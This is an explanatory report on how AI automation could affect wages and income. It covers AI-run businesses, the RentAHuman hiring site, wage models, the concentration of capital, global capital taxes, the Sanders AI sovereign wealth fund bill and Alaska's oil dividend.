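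Mona had caused part of the problem. After some pastries went to waste in the summer, it stopped ordering fresh food and kept only a packaged chocolate ball with a long shelf life. Families and office workers came in at lunchtime, found nothing to eat and left, according to Kenh14's Vietnamese report *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026). By then, a newer OpenAI model had replaced Mona's original one, but the change had not fixed the business.

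The café has stayed open for months on sales too low to pay two baristas, so Andon Labs presumably covers the shortfall. In both businesses the agent does the hiring, but the lab pays the staff from its own capital as an experiment, and its people can overrule the agent. Workers could sue Andon Labs, an ordinary company, for unpaid wages. Neither business has a surplus, and any surplus would belong to the lab.

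### RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks. People register with a list of skills and an hourly rate. An agent or a person posts a task with a price, workers apply, and the site holds the payment until the task is done. Agents can connect to the site directly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI systems to outside software.

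Within two weeks the site claimed 539,000 registered workers. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every task that was publicly listed on 20 February, 303 in all. Many tasks asked for more than one worker, and one social-media campaign could ask for 500. The sign-ups look very different beside the work on offer:

| RentAHuman in February 2026 | Number |
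|---|---|
| Registered workers, as the site reported them | 539,000 |
| Applications to the 303 listed tasks | 50,953 |
| Workers wanted for those tasks | 12,049 |
| Places filled | 295 |
| Tasks marked completed | 37 |
| Completed tasks with a worker on record | 2 |

Fewer than one in ten registered workers had applied for any of these tasks, even if every application came from a different person. There were about 170 applications for each place filled. Mehta and Deshkumar's breakdown shows that 295 workers were taken on, 2.4% of the number wanted. They also give 295 as the number of tasks, out of 303, that were at least partly filled, but that cannot be right because 168 were still open.

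Total payments were probably tiny. At the median price of $25 per worker, 295 places would come to about $7,400, or 1.4 cents per registered worker. The true figure is probably lower, because 194 of those places were in nine tasks, mostly social-media campaigns, and a poster may pay only $1 for a follow or a like. A filled place also does not prove that the poster paid. Posters can close a task whether or not anyone has done it, which may explain why 35 of the 37 completed tasks had no worker on record. These figures leave out any tasks that posters had deleted, and they cover one day in the site's first month, so the site may have grown busier since.

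It is also unclear how many of the employers were AIs. Of the 303 tasks, 204 came through the ordinary web page and 99 (32.7%) came from programs: 47 through MCP, from ten accounts, and 52 with API keys, the passwords that let one program use another. Some of these look like the work of agents. An account with the name of a coding assistant, "Cursor Agent", posted parts of a larger job, and another called "Clawdia" requested an urgent delivery. But a person can also use an API key, or approve each step an agent takes. Mehta and Deshkumar call 32.7% a lower bound on automated posting, since a program can also operate a web browser. The share posted by AI agents could be lower, because the figure would also include simple scripts with no AI in them.

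Workers on RentAHuman cannot tell whether a poster uses a program, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all those that did. An unpaid worker there may have only the poster's account name, whereas an unpaid shop assistant at Andon Market knows whom to sue. Some posters used the site for fraud and other abuse.

Excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars, prices ranged from $1 to $1,000, and more than a third were under $10. The site is meant to give AIs access to human bodies, but a worker could do about 92% of the tasks from anywhere. This means applicants compete with people in every country, including those where $10 is a good day's pay. It also means AIs may soon do many of the tasks themselves.

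### Comparative advantage

Andon Labs' agents hired people to do physical work the agents could not do, such as stacking shelves for Luna and pouring coffee for Mona. That reason for hiring would disappear if robots became good and cheap. Firms could still have a reason to hire people because of comparative advantage, Ricardo's principle about trade between unequal countries. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less other work to do it than someone else would.

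Suppose an AI can use an hour of computing time to translate 60 pages or to inspect six roofs with a drone. In an hour, Ana can translate one page or inspect two roofs. The AI is faster at both, but it gives up ten pages of translation for each roof it inspects, while Ana gives up only half a page. If she inspects two roofs, she frees 20 minutes of computing time, enough for the AI to translate 20 pages. A firm would pay her up to the price of those 20 pages for the hour, though she could translate only one page in that time.

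This is a reason for optimism, but it depends on what the firm would do with the spare 20 minutes. If it had plenty of idle computers, Ana would be saving it almost nothing. Her pay also depends on what a page is worth. She could earn up to $20 an hour at $1 a page, but no more than 20 cents at a cent a page. In both cases trade leaves her better off than translating for a living, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee more than that.

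Restrepo applies the same reasoning to a whole economy, where a worker's wage is $A c_s$. Here $A$ is the output from a unit of compute and $c_s$ is the compute needed to replace the worker. For Ana, $A$ is 60 pages an hour and $c_s$ is a third of an hour, so her wage is 20 pages. Competition pushes her pay up to that level, because if a firm paid her less, another could profit by offering more. People earn most by choosing the task they can do that would take the most compute, so $c_s$ refers to that task.

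This limit also applies to work that firms never automate. Suppose a machine could make pots as good as a potter's for $30 an hour in compute and power. If potters charged more than $30, firms would buy machines. If many people who had lost other jobs took up pottery, potters' pay might fall to $12 an hour, and firms would keep hiring people because they were cheaper. In Restrepo's model, such work stays human because it pays too little to be worth automating. As with live sport, the limit would not hold if buyers insisted on a person.

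### How fast the wage could fall

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that takes a person half an hour and costs an AI $6 of compute today would cost the AI 46 cents a year later. The most a person could earn by matching the AI's price would fall from $12 an hour today to 92 cents after one year and 7 cents after two.

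That pace is unlikely to apply to most jobs. Reaching a fixed benchmark score is something like passing a science exam, and getting from there to doing the job reliably can cost far more. Physical work also needs a robot, and motors, batteries and electricity do not get 13 times cheaper in a year. The 13-fold fall also cannot go on forever. In Restrepo's model, the compute a task needs eventually settles at some level above zero. The example applies best to tasks done entirely on a computer, which include much office work.

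Mona's job comes close to a real example. If its tokens cost about $50 a day, an owner who was satisfied with its work would pay a human manager no more than $50 a day to replace it. At the moment a human would be worth more, because almost any café manager would have kept ordering pastries. A human manager could earn more than $50 a day only for as long as they did the job better than Mona.

Workers can also change tasks. If the price of translation falls to a few cents, a translator can move to inspecting roofs, so her wage depends on the best-paid work she can still do. Restrepo describes two possible paths. If software is ready but chips are scarce, AIs take over a worker's tasks in order, starting with those that need the least compute, and her wage changes gradually as she shifts to harder work. If chips are plentiful but software is missing, an AI takes over each task as soon as the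 software for it exists. A worker might earn a large premium while her last task still needs a person, but once software could do it, her wage would suddenly drop to the value of the compute needed to do her work.

### Why scarce compute could keep wages up

The price of compute depends on what else people want to do with it. Suppose a firm earns $50 an hour by using a chip to design drugs, and a customer-service task would take 15 minutes on the same chip. The electricity might cost two cents, but the firm would also lose $12.50 in earnings from drug design. It would rather pay a person up to $12.50 to do the task and keep the chip designing drugs. The more valuable the work AIs can do elsewhere, the more a firm gains by hiring people for the remaining tasks.

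Better software can weaken this argument, though. If next year's model does the same task in 13 times less chip time, about 70 seconds, an hour on the chip would have to earn $650 for the limit on the person's pay to stay at $12.50. If the hour still earned $50, the limit would fall to 96 cents. Scarce chips help workers only while the value of a chip-hour rises as fast as the chip time per task falls.

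Restrepo expects the value of compute to fall as firms build more of it, until it reaches a steady level. A lasting shortage would change that. For example, if governments capped the number of chips, firms would save them for the most valuable work and keep hiring people for everything else. An electricity shortage would similarly limit the use of chips, but it would also raise the cost of people's heating, transport and food.

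### Why a positive wage may not be enough to live on

Restrepo's formula always gives a positive wage, but it has no term for what a person needs to stay alive. The economic historian Gregory Clark made this point with horses in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). Britain had more than three million working horses in 1901, but engines took over much of their work, and by 1924 there were fewer than two million. Clark observed that some wage would have kept every horse in a job, but that wage was too low to pay for the horse's feed.

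A minimum wage would not solve this. If a firm can get an hour's work done by AI for 92 cents, a law that sets pay at $19 an hour gives it a reason to buy compute instead of hiring a person. The law does help the staff at Andon Market today, because no machine can do their job for anything close to $19 an hour.

Restrepo's model provides a strong argument against the comparison with horses. He imagines moving a small share of workers into a zone without AI, where they produce and trade with one another as they did before AI, and make as much as they did then. In a competitive economy, no such move could raise output, so on average these workers must already produce and earn at least that much outside the zone. The average wage therefore cannot fall below its level before AI. A wage of 92 cents would be possible for some people, but not for everyone, because the barber and the baker could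 always go back to trading bread for haircuts.

But the barber and the baker also need a building, flour and fuel. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails when production needs other things that are in fixed supply, because the zone would have to compete for them with the AI economy. For example, an acre of farmland might grow 180 bushels of maize a year and rent for $160 a year. If an AI company offers $1,000 a year to cover it with solar panels, a farmer who wants to keep growing maize has to match the offer. The extra $840 adds $4.67 to the cost of a bushel, which is about what a bushel costs now, so the price of maize would roughly double. The price of the baker's bread would rise too, even if computing became almost free.

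AI could also make these things less scarce by finding cheaper energy or raising crop yields, and Restrepo expects this to limit the damage. He adds that even without such help, wages and land rents combined would still rise, and that people own the land. But they own unequal amounts of it, so the owner of that acre would gain $840 a year, while a family that has only its wages would pay for that gain through higher bread prices.

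## Living on investment income after automation

People who owned enough shares in robots and data centres could live without a wage, as some landowners live on rent. Interest, dividends and rent already make up about a fifth of American household income. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider a future in which capital income makes up nearly all of it. They conclude that almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when machines replaced labour, or to their heirs, unless governments taxed capital steeply worldwide.

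### Why more capital has meant higher wages

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more of their income and earn better returns on it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital has needed workers to use it.

Saving by the rich has tended to lower the return on capital and raise wages. A roofer with a second hammer loses less time when the first one breaks, but a third adds almost nothing because she has only two hands. If savers keep paying for more hammers, the owners have to rent them out for less, including the ones they already had. Better tools also make roofers worth more to firms, which tends to raise their wages.

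Whether the owners gain as a group depends on how fast the return falls as capital grows. Suppose capital of 100 earns 10%, or 10 a year. If doubling the capital pushes the return down to 4%, the owners' income drops to 8. If the return falls only to 8%, their income rises to 16. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise the amount of capital per worker when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. As capital grows, the owners' share of income falls if the elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1.

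Most evidence puts the historical figure below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found this result robust, at least for the United States. They also point out that if machines could already multiply without workers, each new invention would have permanently sped up growth, but the leading economies have grown at a fairly steady rate for centuries.

Robots that need no operators remove the limit set by the number of workers. The elasticity then rises above 1, and the owners' share climbs towards 100%. Pay need not fall, as in Restrepo's model. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI cuts the labour share whenever the elasticity is above 1, but cuts the wage only when it is above about 3. Between those values, workers earn more each year but receive a shrinking share of total income.

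People's investment income would also depend on which capital they own. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect labour's share of income to recover if even some essential tasks still need people. If AI can do them all, they expect nearly all income to go to physical capital such as robots and computing hardware. Income from AI software would be high at first and then very low, because the software can be copied onto all available hardware, which would be scarce. On this view, data centres are a better long-run investment than AI models.

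The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that capital's share can rise without reaching 100%. For capital to grow without limit, each additional machine must earn enough to cover its loss of value and the return savers demand. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, a machine that costs 100 has to earn 33 a year, however many machines already exist. If a new machine would earn less, building stops, and capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

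This correction to the endpoint is fair, but hardware loses value quickly because better hardware keeps getting cheaper, which lets the same savings buy more of it. Even a capital share of 80% would leave most households short, since wages and other pay now make up 60% of their income.

### Who owns the capital now

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give a US figure of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For shares in listed companies it is above 0.9. It would be 0.9 if a tenth of the population owned all the shares in equal parts and everyone else owned none. The wealthiest 1% of households hold 54% of household-owned shares, and the poorest half hold 1%.

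In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stocks. Trammell and Patel note that this share had been falling, but it has since risen slightly. The Federal Reserve's 2025 survey found that 56% of families owned stocks, down from 58%, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Incomes are up, but debt payments are squeezing more households*. Wealth overall has also become more concentrated. The top 1% held 31.7% of it in late 2025, nearly as much as the bottom 90% combined, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026).

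If all kinds of wealth benefited equally from automation, income inequality would rise to about the level of wealth inequality, 0.75. But poorer families hold much of their wealth in their homes, and a robot factory has no use for a cheap house. The land under the house is worth little too, since the price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

Ordinary savers may not be able to buy shares in the companies that gain most. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel attribute this to the growing importance of secret technology, which outsiders find hard to value. A large investor can pay experts to assess a private company, while someone with a pension account has to wait until it lists on the stock exchange, when most of its growth may be over.

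### Two savers over fifty years

If everyone saved the same proportion of their income and earned the same return, inequality after automation would settle at a high level. Trammell and Patel suggest an income Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If people saved different proportions of their income, as they do now, inequality would keep rising.

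Suppose two people each start with 100 and earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything and the other spends half the income. After 50 years the first has about 11,700 and the second about 1,150. The second person is more than eleven times as rich as at the start and can spend 57 a year instead of 5, but owns only 9% of their combined wealth. Before automation, the first person's saving would have lowered the return for both and raised the second person's wage. With robots the return stays at 10%, so nothing narrows the gap between them.

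Unequal returns have a similar effect. If both reinvested everything but the second could get only 8%, the second would end with about 4,700, or 29% of the total.

Investment returns, however high, don't help someone who has nothing to invest. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Today they and their children can save from their pay. If wages were too low to save from, a child's prospects would depend on how much wealth the parents had and how much of it they passed on. Poor countries would have a similar problem. They have been catching up with rich ones by importing machines for underused workers, and Trammell and Patel expect that catch-up to slow or stop.

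### Richer with a smaller share

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to push wages down, possibly below subsistence, but still to make most people far better off. They consider a tenfold rise in output very conservative, and they think that owning even a little capital would probably pay for a comfortable retirement. They are hardly neutral, since they run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

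In the Federal Reserve's survey, the median holding among families with stocks was $77,400 in 2025, which would pay about $3,900 a year at a 5% return. If output grew tenfold and capital's share of it rose from 40% to nearly all, capital income would grow about 25-fold. A family with the median holding would then get about $97,000 a year, more than the present median family income of $82,200. This assumes that the family kept its share of all capital, but its share would shrink if it spent the income while others reinvested theirs.

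The poorest quarter of households had a median net worth of $1,700, down from $3,800 three years earlier, according to Money Talks News' *Americans’ Wealth and Income Are Up, but Credit Card Debt Is Too*. With the same 25-fold growth, they would get about $2,100 a year, and the 44% of families without stocks might get even less. So small holdings might be enough for families in the middle of the stock-owning half, but most others would need transfers.

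Barnett and colleagues are also confident about transfers. Over a century, public social spending in rich countries has grown from under 10% of output to between 15% and 35%, even though the wealthy would rather not pay for it. They calculate that if US tax revenue grew tenfold along with output, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year. But most federal revenue now comes from taxes on pay. Revenue would keep up with output only if the government taxed capital about as heavily as it taxes wages today, which Trammell and Patel expect to be difficult.

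Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and a life without ageing in a world where other people own galaxies. He thinks a very small tax would make everybody rich in such an economy. He worries about inequality because wealth turns into power. Trammell and Patel share this worry, which is their main reason for wanting to spread ownership as well as income. A person who lives on a small share of a huge output is safe only while the owners of the rest are unwilling or unable to change the rules.

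### Would people still pay for people?

If the owners of capital spent their income on other people's work, some of it would return to workers as wages. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson predicts lasting demand for work that people value because a person did it. He expects human art to become more desirable as AI art becomes common, and he doubts that factory goods available to everyone will impress a romantic partner. He also finds Trammell and Patel inconsistent, because they assume that people will keep comparing themselves with their neighbours, and he thinks such people will also pay for rare handmade things.

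Trammell took up this objection in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), and began by making the strongest case for the other side. Let a consumer's satisfaction be

$$u = 10\,(1 - e^{-K}) + (1 - e^{-L})$$

where $K$ is the amount of machine-made goods and $L$ the amount of human work that the consumer buys. Machine-made goods can add at most 10 to satisfaction and human work at most 1, so this person is hardly a romantic. Hold $L$ at 1, since the number of people is fixed, and let $K$ grow. Prices follow the satisfaction that one more unit brings. At $K = 1$, people's work takes 9% of spending. At $K = 5$ it takes 52%, and at $K = 10$ it takes 99%, because the consumer has all the machine-made goods anyone could want and one more is worth almost nothing.

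Trammell nevertheless thinks the labour share will probably fall towards zero. The formula treats machine-made goods as one product that people tire of, but firms keep inventing new products. Coca-Cola's original drink had over half of the US soda market in 1940 and has less than a fifth now. Rivals made hundreds of different drinks rather than exact copies. People's time is also limited, so going to a concert will mean giving up an evening of whatever entertainment AI has come up with by then. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation currently come to less than 0.6% of US output.

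The soda comparison is weaker than it looks, because football fans care much more about who is playing than soda drinkers care about who filled the bottle. Trammell grants that it might be impossible, at any expense, to build a machine that people would rather watch than Lionel Messi. But a few stars could collect most of what fans spend. A high labour share would help the average household only if the demand were for ordinary people's work, such as cooking, teaching or keeping others company, and good substitutes seem easiest to imagine for those jobs.

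### Who guarantees the shares?

Trammell and Patel assume that companies will keep paying dividends and courts will keep protecting shareholders as they do now. Mowshowitz lists this among the essay's unstated assumptions, which include that people remain the main owners of capital, that they can still make sensible decisions about it among far cleverer machines, and that the law protects property on any scale. He says the conclusion is basic mathematics if all of these hold, but he doesn't believe they would. Thompson also finds it odd that AI could do everything yet remain under human control and the property law of 2025.

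In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit expects people's share of capital to fall to roughly zero, even without theft. Fast technical change creates new kinds of assets, and AIs would know sooner than people which ones were worth owning. An index fund would not solve this, because it can only hold publicly traded assets. The shift of corporate capital into private firms is a mild version of the same problem. If AIs could own property themselves, the people in the example would all be in the second saver's position, and the AIs would reinvest everything.

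Kulveit also doubts that voters could keep control of the state. Their control has depended on the state needing people to staff its offices and army, and on rulers fearing revolt, and he expects both to weaken at about the same time as wages. Trammell and Patel anticipate this objection, arguing that power can come from the ability to do damage, for example with engineered viruses, as well as from being useful. Kulveit answers that viruses threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that such a threat would give the state a reason to want fewer people.

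These objections apply to the proposed remedy at least as much as to the forecast. Tax collectors need the same courts, registers and police as shareholders, so a government too weak to protect its citizens' dividends from AIs would also be too weak to tax the AIs' owners.

### A global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive tax on capital and a particularly heavy tax on large inheritances. They accept that this would slow growth, since growth in an automated economy comes from reinvested profits.

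Whether a lower tax on investment income is better for a poor person depends on how long she can wait. Suppose an investor has 100, earns 10% a year and reinvests whatever is left after tax, and the government gives the tax to someone who owns nothing. With a 30% tax on the investor's income, she gets 3 in the first year. The fortune grows by 7% a year, so after 50 years it is about 2,900 and she gets 88 a year. With a 10% tax, she gets only 1 in the first year, but the fortune grows by 9% a year and after 50 years she gets 74. Her yearly payment is larger under the lower tax only after about 59 years. With no tax, the fortune would reach about 11,700 after 50 years, but she would get nothing.

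Albrecht warns that before wages disappear, workers would pay for a tax on investment income. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax, a 50% tax means machines must earn 10% before tax. Firms then build fewer machines, each worker has less equipment, and wages fall. A worldwide tax would not prevent this, since savers can spend their money instead of investing it. The argument is standard and probably right about wages, but it leaves out transfers funded by the tax, which Mowshowitz points out can also raise workers' living standards.

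The tax has to be global because capital moves. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and she sends all new investment to the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about eight years. At a 100% return, which is conceivable if robots build robots, this takes less than a year. Full automation would also let companies build factories in places with no trained workers, and perhaps on the open sea or in space, where no country has jurisdiction.

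So every government with room for robot factories would have to agree, including the United States, China and the Gulf states, and one large holdout could spoil the arrangement. Today the rest of the world can put pressure on a tax haven because its economy is small. The United States got Switzerland to abandon bank secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America. But a haven that attracted most of the world's robots could soon outgrow the countries that might want to punish it.

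Current negotiations are far from this. The UN is drafting a tax convention, which *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) describes as an umbrella agreement with two protocols, one on cross-border services and one on tax disputes. All member states are taking part except the United States, which left in February 2025, according to Eurodad's *Momentum builds in UN Tax Convention negotiations*. The countries aim to finish the text in 2027, and Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) reports that formal drafts of all three agreements are out. National Herald's *Fossil fuel firms may face global climate tax under proposed UN framework* reports that the negotiators have dropped a plan for a global register of assets.

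A government can get around the mobility problem by taxing its residents on everything they own anywhere, so that moving a factory abroad doesn't reduce the owner's tax. The register matters because the government has to know what they own. An earlier agreement, the 15% minimum tax on large companies, applies to the companies rather than their owners, and the Trump administration obtained an exemption for major US technology firms, according to IPS Journal's *It's time to settle up*.

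Taxing owners works only if the owners stay. In November 2026 Californians voted on a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. According to CBS News, a Stanford study found that billionaires who had already left had taken about $540 billion, or 30% of the state's billionaire wealth, out of the tax's reach. The study found that the tax might raise $30 billion, not the $100 billion its supporters expected. A national tax would probably lose less, because moving abroad is much harder than moving to Nevada and American citizens owe federal tax wherever they live.

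Voters rejected the measure, with 52% against, and narrowly approved a ban on future state taxes on financial assets. The committee that campaigned for both results raised more than $333 million, much of it from technology billionaires, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. This is evidence against Barnett and colleagues' view that rich people have little influence on such decisions. But in the same election, Washington and Colorado backed higher taxes on incomes above $1 million. Voters seem more willing to tax high incomes than wealth, and in an automated economy most high incomes would come from capital.

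A country could also act alone by taxing land and other natural resources, which nobody can move. Trammell and Patel dismiss this as a cure for inequality, because natural resources earn only about 5% of world income and a tax cannot take more than that. The revenue could still be enough to support people. If US output grew tenfold to about $300 trillion a year and resources kept a 5% share, taxing all of that share would raise $15 trillion a year, or about $44,000 per American. The whole world would have to agree only if the aim were to limit how much the richest own.

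Trammell and Patel want to tax large inheritances and top up small ones, which would spread ownership of capital. If a government only taxes the income from capital and pays out the revenue in cash, the same people still own the capital. Growiec and colleagues suspect that these owners would hide their capital and lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits, so they think it would be safer to give every citizen a holding of capital that nobody can sell. The payments would then rise with the profits.

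## A public fund that owns shares in AI companies

In June 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would move half the shares of the largest AI companies into a public wealth fund. Americans would own the fund collectively, and none of them could sell their part of it. Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value each year on payments and services. OpenAI and President Trump have suggested smaller public stakes. Alaska and Norway have run funds built on oil money for decades, so there is some evidence of what happens to such a fund once politicians depend on it.

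### The Sanders bill

A company would owe the tax if it took in more than $200 million a year from AI. Four lines of business would count: running AI data centres, making chips and other equipment for them, developing or selling AI models that took at least 10^25 computing operations to train, and making advanced robots. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) notes that this would include Nvidia, Dell, Tesla and Waymo as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. A bank that used AI to replace half its staff would owe nothing. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to split off its AI business, and only that part would pay.

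Companies would pay once, in new shares. Suppose a company has 100 million shares at $50 each. It issues another 100 million to the Treasury, which then owns half. The company has spent no cash, but each old share is now a claim on half as much of the company, so its price should fall to about $25. If the company later gives 1 million shares to its staff, it would have to give the government another 1 million to keep the government's stake at half. A company that underpaid would owe 60% instead of 50%.

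The cost therefore falls on existing shareholders, including people saving for retirement. Eight technology companies with large AI businesses make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). A family with the median $77,400 in shares, all in an S&P 500 fund, would have about $31,000 in those eight companies. It would lose at most half of that, or $15,500. The loss would probably be much smaller, because the tax would reach only the AI part of each company. If the public fund paid $1,000 a person each year, a family of three would recover even the largest loss in about five years. A family with $10 million in the same index fund might lose $2 million and would never recover it. A family with no shares would gain from the start.

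The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* puts the first year's payment at over $1,000 for everyone in America. (Reason's headline is wrong: the sum is per year, not per month.) The arithmetic holds. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, and dividing it among about 343 million people gives $1,020 each. Larger payments would need a far larger fund:

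| Yearly payment per person | Fund needed at a 5% payout | Value of the AI companies if the fund owns half |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $7 trillion | $14 trillion |
| $5,000 | $34 trillion | $69 trillion |
| $15,000 | $103 trillion | $206 trillion |

Even $15,000 is just under the official US poverty line for a person living alone. If the shares returned 10% a year and the fund paid out half of that, it would take about 55 years to grow from $7 trillion to $103 trillion. With a 20% return and the same 5% payout, it would take 19 years. The fund could replace wages only if AI companies became many times more valuable than they are now. That could well happen in an economy where most income goes to the owners of machines, but the payments would be small during the years when people were losing their jobs.

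The source of the cash is also unclear. Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell its shares. Without sales, the money has to come from dividends, and many AI companies pay little or nothing. To bring the fund $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because the other half would go to private shareholders. For comparison, the Congressional Research Service cites projections of close to $600 billion for AI-related investment in the United States in 2026. The fund could choose to sell some shares instead. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, the government's stake would fall from 50% to about 24% in 14 years.

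The bill authorises yearly spending from the fund, but Congress would still have to pass a law each year to release the money. Congress could spend all of it on health care, education or housing and make no payments to citizens, who would have no grounds to sue.

### The commission

An independent commission of seven people would manage the fund. The president would appoint them from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and no more than four could belong to one party. Members would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

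The commission would vote the government's shares and fill as many board seats as those shares allow. Half the votes is enough to block any decision but just short of enough to pass one. In practice it would often be enough to pass one too, since many small shareholders never vote. Founders would also lose control. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta through a special class of shares with extra votes. The government would get half of every class, which would cut his share of the votes to about 30%.

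Government representatives on the boards would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even when it cost the company money, and shareholders could not sue them for it. They would not be required to promote high payouts. A commission that took public safety seriously might delay a profitable model, which would lower the fund's value.

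### OpenAI's and Trump's smaller stakes

OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund two months earlier in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which it described as exploratory. The fund would invest in AI companies and pass the proceeds to citizens, including those with no investments of their own. In July, news broke that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that other AI companies do the same, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*.

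In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke estimate that 5% of six large companies would be worth about $800 billion. A 5% yearly payout from that would come to $117 a person. They also calculate that if the government sold a tenth of the shares each year and the price rose 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years, or some $4,100 per American, and the fund would then be empty. They favour a permanent fund.

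Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want the government as an owner because it would protect them against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. Even if these suspicions are right, the shares could still be worth something to the public, but a company that gives away 5% to win the government's goodwill may gain more than the government does.

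Trump ordered plans for a national wealth fund in February 2025, but only Congress can create one. His administration has instead bought stakes in individual companies. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* lists 43 deals, costing about $30 billion in total. The largest is a 9.9% stake in the chip maker Intel. The government paid $8.9 billion for it, and its value rose to $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion. Selling it at that price would raise enough for a single payment of $120 to each American. No money from these stakes goes directly to citizens.

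Trump said in June that a public stake in AI companies "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) reported. His officials disagree about how the public should hold the shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children, according to Fortune. By 1 October Trump had said only "I might" when *TIME* asked him about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reported. A deal with either company would probably need an act of Congress, because the law that let the government buy shares in Intel was about chips.

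In 2026 Britain launched a £500 million fund that invests in domestic AI start-ups. Its purpose is to make the country less dependent on foreign AI, not to pay citizens, and the whole fund comes to about £7 per person.

None of the American proposals is close to becoming law. In mid-August, BillTrack50 listed the Sanders bill as before the Senate Finance Committee with no cosponsors. The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, with 56 seats in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress* describes a Democratic agenda that covers electricity bills, independent safety tests and liability for harm, with no public fund. Trump could also veto a compulsory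 transfer of shares, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers.

In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, and a Reuters-Ipsos poll in October found that most respondents wanted stronger oversight. But people who want tighter rules may not want the government to own the companies, and Californians rejected a one-time tax on billionaires' wealth in the same election.

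### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Under a 1976 amendment to the state constitution, at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals go into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which now holds $91 billion. The constitution forbids lawmakers to spend the principal but lets them spend the fund's earnings. An ordinary law, rather than the constitution, created the dividend.

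For over thirty years the state followed the formula in that law, which gave residents about half of the fund's average earnings over five years. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the earnings on government, and 83% said no. After the oil price collapsed, Governor Bill Walker faced a large deficit, and in 2016 he vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so people got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator sued, but in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court sided with the governor and ruled that the dividend must compete for money every year like any other programme.

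A 2018 law lets the legislature take about 5% of the fund's five-year average value each year, but it doesn't fix how much of that goes to residents. The dividend has since depended on each year's budget fight. It was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, and Fortune reports $1,200 for 2026. The old formula is still law and would have paid well over $3,000 in 2025.

The $1,200 dividend costs the state about $760 million, roughly a fifth of what the legislature takes from the fund. The rest pays for schools, police and other services. If Congress split the Sanders fund's payout the same way, each American would get about $200 a year.

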